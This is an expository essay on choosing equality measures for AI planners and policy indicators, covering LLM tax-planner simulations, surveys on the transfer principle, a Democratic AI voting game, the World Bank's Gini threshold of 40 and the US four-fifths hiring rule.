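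Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the Gini index in *LLM Economist*, which simulates up to 100 workers with incomes and personal backgrounds modelled on US census data. The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax. Karten and colleagues chose utility because economists since James Mirrlees have defined optimal taxes in terms of it, and because the best tax rate depends on how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to different people. Their objective also includes the disutility of labour, which equality times productivity omits.

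Dividing by income creates a new problem, because the weights do not have to add up to 1. Suppose the utility of an income x is 2(√x − 1), a version of Karten and colleagues' formula without labour. A worker with an income of 100 then contributes 18/100, or 0.18, to the score, while a worker with 25 contributes 8/25, or 0.32, so the score would rise if every worker's income fell from 100 to 25. The planner does not seem to have exploited this, as Karten and colleagues report that the total supply of labour held up, but the problem makes percentage gains in the score hard to interpret.

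The researchers claim in their summary to improve on Saez's solution, but Saez's solution scored higher in their detailed results. With seven tax brackets, the language model's schedule scored 93 per cent above the US schedule, while the Saez schedule, which the researchers found by searching around the model's solution, scored 114 per cent above the US schedule. The Saez formula also scored higher with three brackets.

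In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model tests policies in a simulator before it chooses one. When its goal was social welfare, it raised income taxes and made them more progressive. Welfare rose by 34 per cent, hours worked fell by 12 per cent and national output fell by 11 per cent. When its goal was to build up the pension fund, it nearly doubled the contribution rate, and output fell by about 2.5 per cent. A planner that maximised equality times productivity would count the lost output against both policies, even if people were glad to work less.

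Other recent designers have written down the weights or kept the measures separate, rather than using a language model's judgement to weigh equality against other goals. *Margin Play* (2026) simulates the government of the Brazilian state of Maranhão, whose reward is a weighted sum. An Atkinson index of equity between zones has a weight of 0.10, and results visible to voters have a weight of 0.20. Anyone who thinks 0.20 overstates the importance of elections can propose a different weight.

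*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) reports output, consumption and the Gini indices of income and wealth separately, so readers can weigh them for themselves. Its simulation runs for up to 300 years but stops early if certain conditions fail. One of these conditions concerns inequality, so somebody still has to decide how much inequality to allow.

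## Asking people what they count as equal

In all the simulations so far, a researcher chose the formula for equality. A designer could instead ask people to compare distributions, let them vote on the rules that produce the distributions, or have a program learn a formula from their answers. Researchers have tried all three, although the third has relied mostly on simulated people.

### Amiel and Cowell's questionnaires

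Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany which of two lists of incomes was more unequal. The students had some training in economics but had not studied how to measure inequality. One question compared these lists:

(1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

The second list is the first list with 1 moved from the third person to the second person. By the transfer principle, this makes the second list more equal, and its Gini index is lower, at 0.331 against 0.343. Only 35 per cent of the students agreed that the second list was more equal, while 42 per cent thought it was more unequal and 22 per cent saw no difference.

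These figures come from *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, in which Jancewicz repeated the study with 132 students in Warsaw and then interviewed some of them. The next table shows how many students in each study agreed with four conditions, first when they compared numbers and then when they read a description in words.

| Condition | 1992, numbers | 1992, words | Poland, numbers | Poland, words |
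|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | 35% | 60% | 38% | 55% |
| Doubling all incomes changes nothing (scale invariance) | 51% | 47% | 42% | 45% |
| Two copies of a society are as unequal as one | 58% | 66% | 51% | 60% |
| Merging two societies with the same third group keeps their order | 57% | 40% | About 50% | 27% |

Even the 51 per cent figure for scale invariance overstates support for the usual measures. Those students said that (5, 8, 10) and (10, 16, 20) were equally unequal, but some of them also said that adding 5 to every income left inequality unchanged or increased it. Only 37 per cent gave both of the answers that fit the usual measures. Another 17 per cent agreed with Kolm's view that inequality stays the same when all incomes rise by the same amount, rather than by the same percentage.

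In *Thinking About Inequality* (1999), the economists Amiel and Cowell asked whether their profession's idea of inequality matches the public's. One of their examples is a society of three poor people and one rich person, in which the poor become rich one at a time.

| Incomes | Gini index |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 10 | 0.150 |
| 5, 5, 10, 10 | 0.167 |
| 5, 10, 10, 10 | 0.107 |

The index rises and then falls. About 26 per cent of the students ranked the lists this way, while 42 per cent gave the opposite pattern, with inequality lowest in the middle. Perhaps the larger group shared Wei's unease about one person bearing all the disadvantage. But answers also vary a good deal with the wording and the order of the lists, so the percentages are not very reliable.

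### Mistakes or a different idea of equality?

Some of these answers reflected confusion. In Poland, 24 per cent of the students answered "the same" both when all incomes doubled and when everyone gained 5. Some of those Jancewicz interviewed had used "the same" to mean "I don't know". When they saw all three lists together, most said the lists had different levels of inequality.

The rejection of the transfer principle is harder to dismiss. Interviewees pointed out that the incomes 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 are evenly spaced, and that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind everyone else. Most had not noticed that the numbers described a transfer. When they learned that their two answers conflicted, some gave up the principle and others changed their answer about the numbers, but all did so reluctantly. One said that moving money to poorer people seemed fair, except in this case.

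*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) tested this explanation on 1,028 adults chosen to represent the French population. Each person compared 40 pairs of lists of five incomes. The two lists in each pair differed by a transfer of one unit of income from a richer person to a poorer one. In 38 per cent of cases people said that the transfer reduced inequality, in 20 per cent they said that it increased inequality, and in 42 per cent they saw no difference.

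The researchers also included four questions with obvious answers, such as whether (2, 6, 10, 14, 18) or (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) is more equal. Only 448 people, or 44 per cent, got all four right. The table shows how often people agreed that each kind of transfer reduces inequality.

| Transfer | Everyone | People who passed all four checks |
|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 45% | 67% |
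| From someone else to the poorest | 42% | 59% |
| From the richest to someone else | 38% | 52% |
| Between two of the middle three | 32% | 39% |

Careless answers clearly lower the figures in the first column. But respondents who passed the checks were also far more willing to accept a transfer that reached the poorest person than one between people in the middle. Random guessing would not produce that pattern. Aymeric and Magdalou compare five earlier studies of students that show a similar one. In those studies, at most 26 per cent of respondents answered every question as the transfer principle requires.

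The Gini index nevertheless did surprisingly well. Aymeric and Magdalou fitted an S-Gini index to each person's answers. Its parameter α is 2 for the ordinary Gini index and higher for someone who gives more weight to the poorest. The median among those who passed the checks was 2.23 or 2.04, depending on the estimation method. If a designer has to choose one formula for the whole population, these medians are good evidence for the Gini index.

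It is weaker evidence that the index represents any particular person. By the first method, a quarter of the estimates were 1.31 or lower and a quarter were 6.31 or higher. The next table applies these values to societies A (12, 12, 12, 24, 40) and B (4, 16, 20, 28, 32), which have the same Gini index.

| α | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| 6.31 | 0.398 | 0.644 |

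Someone at the lower quartile would call A more unequal, and someone at the upper quartile would call B far more unequal. An agent that uses the ordinary Gini index would be indifferent between A and B, although many of the people it represents have a clear preference.

### Voting on rules in an investment game

People have nothing to gain or lose by their answers to a questionnaire. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people vote on rules that affected their own pay. Groups of four played an online game for ten rounds under each of two rules. The "head" player received 10 coins per round, and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a referee divided it.

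There were three standard rules for dividing the fund. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the coins they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the *fraction* of their own coins they put in, so a poor player who gives everything gets more than a rich player who gives half. If the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

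| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each other player | Gini index after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.116 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 0.154 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 0.026 |

The last column includes the 5 coins that the head player kept. An agent that judged this round by the Gini index would choose the liberal egalitarian rule, but the rule also affects how much players contribute. Under equal shares, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 coins back, and contributions fell over time. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players soon learned to contribute more, while the head player's contributions stayed flat.

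Koster and colleagues wanted a program to find a rule that people would vote for. They first trained neural networks on data from earlier games to imitate how people played. A second program tried out rules on these virtual players and used reinforcement learning to win as many of their votes as possible. The researchers tested the result on new players, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, real players tried the program's rule and one rival rule before they voted.

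| Rival | Share of votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own returns | 57% |
| Human referees | 62% |

The human referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously. The program's narrowest victory was over the liberal egalitarian rule. Its share of the vote fell from 64.5 per cent when everyone started with 10 coins to 47.4 per cent in the most unequal games, where one player had 10 and the others had 2 or 4 each. The 47.4 per cent share is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

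The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half. Koster and colleagues gave the program no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to draw on a two-dimensional chart and describe in words.

The Gini index cannot express this rule because it depends only on how much people have, not on what they did to get it. The French respondents compared lists of incomes that didn't show how people had earned them, so they could not say that contributions matter. What people seem to mean by equality may therefore depend on how much researchers tell them about the situation.

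### Self-interest and majorities

People may vote for a rule because it pays them more, whether or not they think it is fair. In early trials, Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a player's vote was the player's own payout relative to the coins they started with. They designed their virtual players to vote on this basis. If one rule pays a virtual player more than another by the equivalent of a single round's coins over the whole game, the player votes for it about 80 per cent of the time, regardless of what the others receive. The program therefore trained on purely self-interested voters, and self-interest may also explain why its rule was popular with real people.

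Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a related objection to learning values from preferences. A preference can come from a considered value, an impulse or social pressure, and a record of choices alone does not show which. In the game, someone who votes for a rule out of principle leaves the same record as someone who votes for it because it pays well.

Self-interest is a bigger problem when the same people always form the majority. In the unequal games, three poorer players faced one richer player, and everyone knew their position before voting. *Deep mechanism design* notes that the poorer majority disfavours libertarian rules in this situation. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest changing the program's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do.

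The game itself gives the minority some protection. Suppose all four players have 10 coins and contribute everything, so the fund grows to 64. An equal split gives each player 16. If three players vote to exclude the fourth, they get 21.3 each, and the Gini index of the payouts rises from 0 to 0.25. But the excluded player can stop contributing. The fund then grows to only 48, and the other three get 16 each, the same as under the equal split.

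In the experiment, the rule trained on simulated selfish players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players when players started with unequal numbers of coins. The richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost money, and the rule was unpopular even with the poorer majority.

A minority with nothing to withhold lacks this protection. The village of 25 in the drought simulation, for example, contributes nothing that the other villages need. If everyone voted for the delivery plan that brought the most water to their own village, the truck might never go to the village of 25. A majority vote would then repeat the neglect seen when the program used the Gini index.

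### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose earlier work on the drought used the Gini index, presented a method in 2026 for learning the formula itself. The method separates what a value means from how important it is to each person, whereas a vote combines the two.

Suppose someone prefers a tax rule that brings more prosperity to one that lowers the Gini index. They may agree that the rejected rule is more equal but care more about prosperity. Or they may think the chosen rule is more equal because it leaves the poorest better off. To tell these cases apart, the program asks people to compare two courses of action once on each value and once overall.

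Watching what people do would not be enough. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

The method starts with a fixed set of comparisons. For each value, a neural network learns to give every action a score, and the scores of a course of action add up to a total. If the totals for two courses of action are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

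exp(R₁)/[exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the totals differ by 1, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. The program adjusts the networks until these predictions fit the answers as well as possible. The resulting scores, which are the same for everyone, are the grounding of the values.

The program also sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights for the values. A group's overall score for a course of action is the weighted sum of the separate scores. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall choices. It then adjusts the weights and the grounding, and repeats both steps.

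Meanwhile, the program learns how to act on behalf of each group. As it tries new courses of action, it regularly has a random selection of people compare some of them, because a formula that fits the original comparisons may fail in situations the program encounters later.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In one, firefighters balance professionalism (following best practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against pedestrian safety and a smooth, comfortable ride. In place of people, they used 15 simulated agents in the first setting and 28 in the second, all with known weights. The next table shows how often the learned formulas agreed with the agents' answers to comparisons the program had not seen.

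| Comparison | No follow-up questions | Earlier method with follow-up questions | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| Firefighters: overall | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| Car: achievement | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Car: safety | 68% | 75% | 88% |
| Car: comfort | 63% | 65% | 75% |
| Car: overall | 77% | 89% | 91% |

The new method did best on every measure in the table. In the car setting, it predicted 91 per cent of overall choices but got a quarter of the comparisons about comfort wrong. A program can predict people's choices well without having learned what they mean by each value. The method also summarised the 14 different sets of weights among the car agents in four to six groups, so some agents shared weights slightly different from their own.

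### The assumption of a shared meaning

These tests did not include equality, which would be a difficult case for the method. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. They mention medicine as a field with such a consensus. The questionnaires suggest that there is no such consensus about equality. On Amiel and Cowell's question about (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), no more than 42 per cent of the students gave the same answer.

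A program that assumed a shared meaning could misread the minority. Suppose it has learned the following scores from most people's answers.

| | Equality | Prosperity |
|---|---|---|
| First tax rule | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second tax rule | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With these scores, anyone who prefers the second rule must give equality a weight below 0.6. Now suppose someone cares only about equality and judges it by the income of the poorest. This person chooses the second rule because the poorest have a higher income under it. If the program keeps the majority's scores, it can fit this choice only by assigning the person a low weight for equality. It would then record a disagreement about what equality means as a low concern for equality.

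Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest separate groundings for different agents as future work. That would fix this error, but the program would then have several formulas for equality and still need a way to choose between their results when the same tax rule applies to everyone. The weighted sum is another limitation, because a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. The model could not represent the view of someone who insists on a minimum of water for everyone before any other goal counts.

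The method also needs a lot of answers. Before the follow-up questions began, each simulated firefighter made 300 comparisons, 100 for each of two values and 100 overall. The simulated agents never got tired or misunderstood a question, whereas more than half of the French respondents failed at least one of four simple checks in a survey of 44 questions. The group has tried an earlier version on data from real people, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

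### What people believe about inequality

People may also misjudge how unequal their own society is. In a survey published in 2011, Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked Americans what share of the country's wealth the richest fifth owned. The average guess was about 59 per cent, but the actual share was about 84 per cent. Schulz and colleagues' model of agents who see only their neighbours offers one possible reason for such errors.

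A strong objection to asking people whether inequality is too high is that they may misjudge how high it is. Suppose someone believes that the richest fifth own 59 per cent of the wealth and finds that acceptable. An agent that sets its satisfaction threshold by this answer would accept the actual distribution, in which the richest fifth own 84 per cent, even though the person never said that 84 per cent is acceptable.

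The objection is much weaker against the questionnaires, because people can compare two lists of five incomes without knowing the real distribution. A designer could therefore ask people to judge distributions they can see in full, and leave the agent to find out which one resembles the actual society. The players in Koster and colleagues' experiment did not have to guess either, since they tried both rules before they voted.

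Respondents may also misread the lists. Excluding the French respondents who failed a check raised acceptance of the transfer principle from 38 to 52 per cent, but it also removed people with little formal education more often than others. Aymeric and Magdalou could not tell careless respondents from those who had struggled with the numbers. A designer who excludes both groups gets cleaner data, but the agent will still affect the people whose answers are missing.

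### A formula that nobody agreed to

Despite these difficulties, a fixed formula is not neutral, because a designer who picks the Gini index also decides how much the poorest person counts, without asking anyone. Koster and colleagues argue that researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the public, and that a vote frees them from having to choose an objective.

It relieves the researchers of only part of that burden, because they still decided that a majority should win, which other rules the program's rule should compete against, and that one rich player should play with three poorer ones. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about preferences in general. A researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and choosing a few already requires some theory of what people value.

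A majority vote also shows only limited consent to a rule. In the closest contest, 45.5 per cent of players preferred the liberal egalitarian rule to the program's. Players did not know whether a person or a program had divided their money, and Koster and colleagues concede that some might have preferred a human referee if they had known. They present their method as a way to develop policies, not as a case for letting AI systems govern.

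A designer can use people's answers without turning them into a single formula. Among the French respondents who passed the checks, only 8 per cent said a transfer from the richest to the poorest person increased inequality. For a transfer between the middle three people, 18 per cent said it increased inequality and 42 per cent saw no difference. An agent could count transfers from the richest to the poorest as a gain in equality with little risk of contradicting the people it serves, and ask them before it acts on transfers between the middle three.

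## The World Bank's line at a Gini index of 40

The World Bank counts a country as highly unequal if its Gini index is above 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1. This gives a designer a threshold for too much inequality, which they can't get by asking people which of two distributions is more equal. At an index of 40, equalizing the incomes of two randomly chosen people would take an average transfer of 40 per cent of the country's mean income.

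Lønborg and Yonzan count 43 economies above the line in 2024, out of 169 with data, down from 72 in 1995 (*Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone*, 2026). One in five people live in these economies, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026).

The count is a headline indicator on the Bank's scorecard, which its executive directors endorsed in December 2023. The World Bank (2024) describes the headline indicators as goals for the whole world, and it uses separate indicators to measure the results of its own projects.

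### The dispute over what to measure

In 2015, the United Nations made reducing inequality one of its Sustainable Development Goals (SDG 10). The goal's first target is for the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent in each country to grow faster than the national average. The World Bank had already used this group's income growth to measure "shared prosperity". The measure covers people whom development agencies particularly want to help, and it often moves in line with the Gini index.

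Others wanted a target that included the rich. The economists Alex Cobham and Andy Sumner campaigned for the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40 per cent. In 2014, Michael Doyle and Joseph Stiglitz proposed that the ratio be no higher than 1 in any country by 2030.

A country can meet the adopted target while its richest people pull further ahead. Suppose the poorest 40 per cent have 15 per cent of all income, the middle half have 50 per cent and the richest tenth have 35 per cent. If their incomes grow by 4, 0.6 and 6 per cent respectively, average income grows by 3 per cent. The incomes of the poorest 40 per cent have grown faster than average, as the target requires, but the Palma ratio has risen from 2.33 to 2.38. The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* adds that the target's measure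 gives more weight to the better-off members of the poorest 40 per cent than to the poorest members.

Edwards (2023), in *World Bank's proposed inequality indicator too weak, experts warn*, describes the campaign to replace the Bank's shared prosperity measure. The economist Jayati Ghosh complained that only 13 countries were getting worse by that measure, although people around the world saw inequality rising. In July 2023, she and more than 200 other economists, including Stiglitz and Thomas Piketty, asked the Bank and the United Nations for a better one. Michael Krake, Germany's representative on the Bank's board, recommended either the Gini index or the Palma ratio because he wanted the Bank to analyse the whole distribution, including the wealth and power of elites.

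The Bank replaced income growth among the poorest 40 per cent with two indicators, the number of countries with a Gini index above 40 and the Prosperity Gap. The Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which people's incomes must be multiplied to reach a fixed standard. The Bank set the standard at $25 a day in the scorecard and had raised it to $28 by 2026. At the $28 standard, someone with $14 a day has a gap of 2, and someone with $7 has a gap of 4.

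The Gini index can improve when the rich lose money and nobody gains, a problem that also affected the AI Economist's objective. The World Bank's second indicator, the Prosperity Gap, guards against this. Suppose three people have $3.50, $7 and $28 a day, and the richest then loses half. The Gini index falls from 42.4 to 28.6, below the World Bank's line for high inequality, but the Prosperity Gap worsens from 4.33 to 4.67. Lønborg and Yonzan note that the Gini index improved in some places during the COVID-19 pandemic because the rich lost proportionally more than the poor.

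These changes to the Bank's scorecard did not alter the United Nations goal. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*, which reports on SDG 10, tracks the share of people living on less than half the median income and labour's share of economic output.

### Why the Gini index, and why 40

*The World Bank's New Inequality Indicator* (Haddad, Mahler and colleagues, 2024) compares five types of measure by four criteria. In this comparison, both the Gini index and the Palma ratio are widely used. The Palma ratio is easier to explain, but only the Gini index satisfies the transfer principle.

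They add that the choice of measure makes little practical difference, because the measures rank countries in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the Gini index and the Palma ratio is 0.999. Pairs like societies A and B, which the two measures order differently, therefore seem to be uncommon among real countries, at least when the differences are large. Moving the line affects the count much more than switching measures does.

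The Bank first planned to set the line at 47, according to people close to the discussions who spoke to Edwards. Max Lawson of the charity Oxfam objected that only 14 per cent of countries were above 47 in 2019, so most governments would take the indicator to mean that their inequality was acceptable. His objection was well founded, since only 16 of the 52 countries that Haddad and colleagues list above 40 are above 47.

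The economist Francisco Ferreira, who once led the Bank's work on inequality, suggested a positive goal instead, which would have counted countries with an index below 30 or falling by at least one point a year. The SDSN (2026), a network of research institutions that publishes an annual index of progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, uses a lower long-term objective of 27.5, the average of the best performers. A country with a steady index of 35 would miss both targets, although the Bank does not classify it as highly unequal.

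Haddad and colleagues give three main reasons for drawing the line at 40. A United Nations progress chart had already used 40 as the start of high inequality. In data since 2000, a line at 40 also separates roughly the most unequal third of countries from the rest. And in a poll of Bank staff who work on poverty and inequality, the median answer was 40 for consumption, but 45 for income.

None of these reasons shows that harm begins at 40. Haddad and colleagues looked for a level at which inequality starts to do more damage and found too little evidence to support any single line. The argument from the most unequal third also depends on the period, since data from the 1990s would have put the line at about 45.

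### Income or consumption

The Bank calculates the index from disposable income for most rich countries and most of Latin America, and from consumption for most poorer countries. Consumption is usually more equal than income, partly because rich households save a larger share of what they earn. In 18 countries with both kinds of data for the same year, the index averaged 4.5 points lower for consumption.

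A single line is therefore stricter for countries that measure income than for those that measure consumption. Haddad and colleagues converted the figures since 2000 to a common basis. More than half would be above 40 if every country measured income, but fewer than a third would be if every country measured consumption.

Based on the staff poll, a simple correction would be to keep 40 for consumption and use 45 for income. Of the 52 countries on the list, 22 are there because of their income figures, and 11 of those, including Türkiye, Mexico and Chile, have an index below 45. With two lines, the list would shrink to 41.

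About two dozen countries have both income and consumption data. When both are recent, Bank specialists choose which to use, generally following the measure the country itself uses to track poverty. The Philippines had an index of 40.7 for income and 37.3 for consumption in 2021. The specialists chose income, so the Philippines is on the list.

### Missing fortunes

Household surveys miss many of the highest incomes because rich people often do not take part or underreport their income. The World Inequality Database, which corrects for this where it can and uses income for every country, gives Gini values 14 points higher on average than the Bank's. If the Bank adopted those figures and kept the line at 40, it would classify many more countries as highly unequal.

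Haddad and colleagues instead moved the line for the database to 59.2, which keeps the number of highly unequal countries the same. Of 151 countries, 125 then have the same classification in both sources. Thirteen countries, including Argentina and Malaysia, count as highly unequal only in the Bank's data, and another thirteen, including India and Thailand, only in the database. Syria has an index of 26.6 in the Bank's data and 63.0 in the database.

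They say that the Bank will have to reconsider the line once it can correct its own data for missing incomes. This is reasonable, but it means that 40 is a line for the Gini index as current household surveys measure it, not a general standard for tolerable inequality.

India shows how much can depend on the data. *Are China and India highly unequal countries?*, from the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, questions whether the Bank is right to leave the two countries off its list of highly unequal countries. *இந்தியாவில் வறுமை குறைந்து ஊதிய இடைவெளி அதிகரித்துள்ளது*, an article in the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar, reports that the Bank put India's index at 23.0 in 2023 and that the best-paid tenth of Indian workers earned about 13 times as much as the worst-paid tenth. Both figures can be right, because the index covers all households and the ratio covers only wages. Reclassifying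 India would add one country to the Bank's list, but it would raise the share of the world's people living in highly unequal countries from a fifth to more than a third.

### Old surveys and sampling error

If a country has no survey for a given year, the Bank uses the most recent earlier survey, or the country's first survey if there is no earlier one. In 2022, the latest survey was more than five years old in 51 of the 169 countries, up from 31 in 2012.

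Trinidad and Tobago is on the list with an index of 40.3 from 1992. The figures for Guyana and Turkmenistan date from 1998, and the one for Belize from 1999. These four countries have therefore kept the same status since 2000, regardless of any changes in their people's incomes.

New data can also change the counts for past years. The original abstract of *The World Bank’s New Inequality Indicator* gave 74 highly unequal countries at the start of the millennium, while the version of May 2025 gives 77. The World Bank's *The geography of high inequality* counts 49 highly unequal countries, including the United States, which is not among the 52 in the May 2025 version, so at least four of those 52 must be missing from the list of 49. The Bank announced another update in *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026).

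Even a recent survey covers only a sample of households, so its Gini index has a sampling error. Haddad and colleagues report that an earlier Bank study ignored changes of up to one point because they are usually not statistically significant, which roughly indicates the size of that error. If a one-point change between two independent surveys were just significant at the usual 5 per cent level, each survey would have a standard error of about 0.36 points. The typical error must be at least that large, since most one-point changes are not significant.

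Jamaica's index was 40.2 in 2021. With a standard error of 0.36, the formula for the chance of a wrong verdict gives a 29 per cent chance that its true index is below the line. For Peru, at 40.3 in 2022, the chance is 20 per cent, though Lønborg and Yonzan now give Peru a value of 41. Twelve of the 52 countries are within one point of the line.

Larger surveys would reduce this error, but not the 4.5-point difference between income and consumption Gini indexes, which reflects a choice about what people should have equal amounts of.

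### Which countries would change sides

The next table takes its values from Haddad and colleagues. It converts consumption to income using their average ratio of 1.13, which is only a rough guide for any one country.

| Country | Survey | Gini index | Alternative choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 2021, income | 40.7 | Use consumption | 37.3, leaves the list |
| Uruguay | 2022, income | 40.6 | Line of 45 for income | Leaves the list |
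| Mexico | 2022, income | 43.5 | Line of 45 for income | Leaves the list |
| Argentina | 2022, income | 40.7 | World Inequality Database, line of 59.2 | 52.9, leaves the list |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1992, income | 40.3 | Drop surveys more than ten years old | No classification |
| Togo | 2021, consumption | 37.9 | Convert to income | About 43, joins the list |
| Burkina Faso | 2021, consumption | 37.4 | Convert to income | About 42, joins the list |

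South Africa (63.0) and Colombia (54.8) would stay on the list under any of the lines considered so far, as long as the Bank kept using its own surveys.

### For and against a sharp line

A sharp line is easy to communicate. Most people can understand that the number of highly unequal countries has fallen from 72 to 43 without knowing what a Lorenz curve is. The Bank also hopes the list will give governments a reason to act. A government just above a published line can't easily argue that its case is different, as it could if officials judged each country separately.

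The line is easier to evade than it looks, because governments collect much of the data. A country could replace its income survey with a consumption survey and leave the list of high-inequality countries without any change in people's lives. Haddad and colleagues do not report that any government has done this deliberately, but they attribute some past crossings of the line to changes in how surveys were carried out.

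Supporters can reply that the total number of countries above the line matters more than any single country's status. Random errors put some countries on the wrong side in each direction, and these errors partly cancel out in the total. The total also fell in both databases. Among the 151 countries they share, it went from 67 in 2000 to 44 in 2022 in the Bank's data, and from 56 to 44 in the World Inequality Database. The indicator is therefore better evidence about the global trend than about a single country such as Peru.

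A small change in a country's index can move it on or off the list. Countries at 39.9 and 40.1 have nearly the same index, but only the second is on the list. Russia joined the list in 2004, left in 2009, returned in 2012 and left again in 2014. Between 2000 and 2022, 51 countries changed status at least once, and 22 of them did so more than once. Setting separate lines, such as 41 for joining and 39 for leaving, would prevent some of these reversals.

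Large changes far from the line do not affect the count. If South Africa's index fell from 63 to 50, the country would still be on the list. The Bank could measure such progress by also adding up how many points each country is above 40. The total for the 52 countries is about 290 points. The twelve closest to the line make up almost a quarter of the count but contribute only 6.5 of these points. South Africa's fall to 50 would remove 13 points, twice as many as moving all twelve below the line.

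Ferreira's proposal would also have rewarded progress far from the line, but it required a fall of one point a year, a pace hardly any country could keep up for a decade. Only the largest 5 per cent of ten-year declines have exceeded 7 points. A one-point fall in a single year could also easily be sampling error. Measuring the decline over five or ten years would make it easier to distinguish real progress from noise, though many of the most unequal countries would first need to carry out more surveys.

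## The four-fifths rule in hiring

US federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978 as a proxy for equal opportunity in employment. They compare selection rates, the share of applicants from each racial, ethnic or sex group that an employer selects. A rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". A group's rate divided by the highest rate is its impact ratio, so the threshold is 0.8.

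The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, adopted the rule jointly with three other agencies. The rates in the next table come from the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979).

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 | No |
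| Black | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | No |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | Yes |

### The rule's legal weight

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to requirements that look neutral but exclude one group far more than another. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in standardised tests for its better-paid jobs. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify, according to the law firm Littler Mendelson's *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). Lawyers call discrimination through such requirements "disparate impact" and intentional discrimination "disparate treatment". Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

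A disparate-impact claim has up to three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

The four-fifths rule concerns only the first step and doesn't settle it. In 1979, the EEOC called it a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. The regulation (EEOC, 2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying, while a larger gap may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

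### Twenty applicants or two hundred

An employer who treats both groups alike can fall foul of the rule by chance. Suppose two groups have n applicants each, and every applicant has an independent 50 per cent chance of selection. X is the number selected from the group we are watching, and Y is the number selected from the other. The first group falls below the line if X is less than 0.8Y, which has the probability

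P(X < 0.8Y) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(X < 0.8y)

where the sum covers every y from 0 to n. Both numbers follow the binomial distribution, so P(Y = y) is C(n, y)/2ⁿ, where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y people from n.

Suppose each group has 20 applicants and the employer selects ten from the other group. Our group then falls below the four-fifths line if the employer selects seven or fewer of its members, which happens 13 per cent of the time. If the employer selects 13 from the other group, our group falls below the line with ten or fewer selected, which happens 59 per cent of the time. Weighting all the cases by their probabilities gives the first figure in the table. The last column repeats the calculation for an employer whose true selection rate for our group is 35 per cent, which makes the true ratio 0.7, so the rule should flag it.

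| Applicants in each group | Flagged when both true rates are 50% | Flagged when the true rates are 35% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 63% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 87% |

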